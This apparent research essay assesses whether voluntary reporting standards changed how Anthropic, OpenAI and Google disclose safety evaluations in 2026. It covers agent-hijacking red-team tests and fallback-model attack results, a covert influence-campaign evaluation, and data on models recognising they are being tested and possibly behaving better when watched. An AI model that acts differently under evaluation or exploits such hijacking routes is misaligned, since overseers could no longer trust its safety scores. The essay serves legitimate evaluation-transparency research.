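Supporters of reporting standards could count Anthropic's table as a success, because STREAM and OpenAI's playbook both say developers should state which safeguards were on. But the order of events fits at least as well with Anthropic responding to public embarrassment. Anthropic may also have planned the table before anyone complained.

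A fixed disclosure form could easily miss that some answers come from an older model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 can answer instead, so a single score may combine results from both models. This especially complicates security tests. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests succeeded against the fallback model. If so, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 measures Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could change it by choosing a different fallback. A report on such a system should state how often the fallback answered.

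Anthropic describes the attack set and safeguards for its main outside test of agent hijacking in some detail. Gray Swan ran the test in 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks, which it selected for working against several models. Anthropic's standard classifiers were on, including the switch to Opus 4.8, but its special defences against hijacking were off. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra defences. The companies' results may therefore come from different safeguard settings.

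Anthropic also left out some older models because the attackers in Gray Swan's competitions had targeted them. Attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it, so including those models would have unfairly favored the new one. Removing them also let Anthropic add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Both choices are sensible, but they make it harder to compare the results with those in earlier reports.

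However, Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, as a security measure for more capable models. Readers may therefore get a better description of the tested system but learn less about how the model behaves without the classifiers.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again stated that tests of malicious agent use ran without the extra safeguards used in production. It also reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic therefore seems to disclose this setting routinely, even when the results are unflattering.

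Other companies would struggle to match these results because this type of test doesn't yet have a complete common standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. It recommends shared benchmarks, separate results for each type of biological risk, and rates of false alarms on harmless requests.

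### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, begins with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. The opening paragraph doesn't say how these tests were run. Readers would especially want to know whether the model's cyber safeguards were on during ExploitBench.

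The page gives more detail about OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent operates a computer. In a simulation of response times, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also discloses that it updated the scaffold, Codex, at the same time, and that the scaffold and model together make tasks 1.9 times faster. That roughly matches the ratio of 75 to 40 minutes, so the shorter time probably reflects both changes. A customer who switched to Astra but kept an older scaffold might save less time.

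Anthropic reports two scores for Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark, 77.9 with partial credit and 41.7 under strict grading. OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra is a little below the first score but far above the second, so readers have to match the scoring rules before they can say which model is better.

OpenAI also revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it on 3 September, adding information about its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour. It clarified which tests it had built after training the model and how one of them related to the training. This matters because a model that has practised on similar situations may pass a test without behaving well in new ones. OpenAI also added that not observing failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in all settings.

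These additions resemble items in OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, so the company may be starting to hold itself to similar expectations. It may equally have been answering readers' questions.

Google was less forthcoming, at least in late 2025. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts Anthropic's 150-page report for that model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which mentioned several tests without giving their results. Anthropic also withheld some results, though its report was much fuller. Both reports came out after STREAM. Length is a poor measure of disclosure, but readers learn very little from a test if the developer doesn't publish the result, however well it describes the method.

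### Some old gaps remain

All three 2025 reports failed the criterion of stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and this still seems to be a problem. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological danger, which concerns help with developing new weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but thinks Anthropic needs to clarify how high the results would have had to be to reach the threshold.

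Some of the evidence came from exercises in which people worked with the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without it, but no report in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can't tell what feasibility score would have changed the decision.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 report describes a test of whether an agent could run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. To reach the company's second threshold for manipulation, a model must run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and be able to build relationships and change people's beliefs. Anthropic used a version of the model with reduced safety training, ran each of two scenarios eight times at three levels of difficulty, and reported the median score at the hardest level.

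The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, in the range associated with the threshold. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish levels of ability, and because the targets were simulated people, who might not react as real people would.

Both reasons are fair, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that opens it to this criticism. But since a nearly perfect score didn't establish the danger, it is hard to see what score could have. The test can reassure people when a model does badly, but it can't show whether a model that does well is dangerous. If Anthropic had first stated which result would count as crossing the threshold, this weakness would have been obvious before anyone ran the test.

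Anthropic has also begun to disclose how often its models recognise that they are being tested, but readers still want it to disclose more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internals to score each conversation from its automated behaviour tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did.

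| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

This is more than most safety reports would have included a year or two ago, and the trend is unwelcome. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This omission matters a lot because the model's safety scores are too good if it behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, but may be about right if it only becomes more talkative.

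Some of the most striking claims in launch announcements aren't benchmark scores. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models helped its engineers formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing before release. The sentence doesn't give the number of agents, the computing cost or how much of the work the engineers did. Reporting standards for benchmarks don't cover such claims, although the same details would help readers judge them.

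### How much credit do the standards deserve?

Supporters of voluntary standards can point out that much of the new information is what the standards call for. Anthropic, for example, states the number of attempts, explains an exclusion, and shows scores under different safeguards. Safety teams might also adopt ideas from the proposals without citing them. STREAM drew on consultations with people from AI companies, and OpenAI wrote a playbook of its own, so safety teams at the leading developers have surely come across these proposals.

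Other evidence also counts against giving the standards much credit. OpenAI had listed the 23 tasks it left out of SWE-bench Verified by the time it announced GPT-4.1, months before STREAM appeared, so the practice of explaining exclusions is older than the standards. STREAM has included a requirement to state what would have changed a conclusion since 2025, and developers still seem to have trouble meeting it.

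Anthropic's own explanations also suggest that the law influences what it reports. The introduction to the Fable 5.1 report says that Anthropic engages outside evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. That introduction doesn't mention STREAM or any other voluntary reporting standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observes that five companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These frameworks aren't test reports, and some still lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. But their timing suggests that legal deadlines have more effect than voluntary recommendations.

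Legal pressure can't explain everything either. The most complete disclosures in the Fable 5.1 report are for coding and question-answering benchmarks, which neither the laws nor STREAM covers. Those benchmarks are the comparison group in the study outlined at the start, so improvements in their disclosure probably have other causes: rivals' published results, public leaderboards, customers who care about price, and outsiders who rerun tests and complain.

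Some developers probably report more than they did in 2025, with voluntary standards contributing at most a little to the change. The standards may have helped by giving critics and safety teams a clearer idea of what to ask for, but no developer has had to fear consequences for ignoring them. This conclusion relies heavily on reports from one company, Anthropic, which was already among the more open developers. Its improvement is weak evidence about companies that publish a few pages or nothing.

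Researchers could get a firmer answer with a few weeks' work by scoring the 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the method that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used. The scorers should include people who didn't help write STREAM, and they should also score how the coding benchmarks were reported, using equivalent fields. If reporting had improved more for biology than for coding, that would be much stronger evidence that STREAM was partly responsible.
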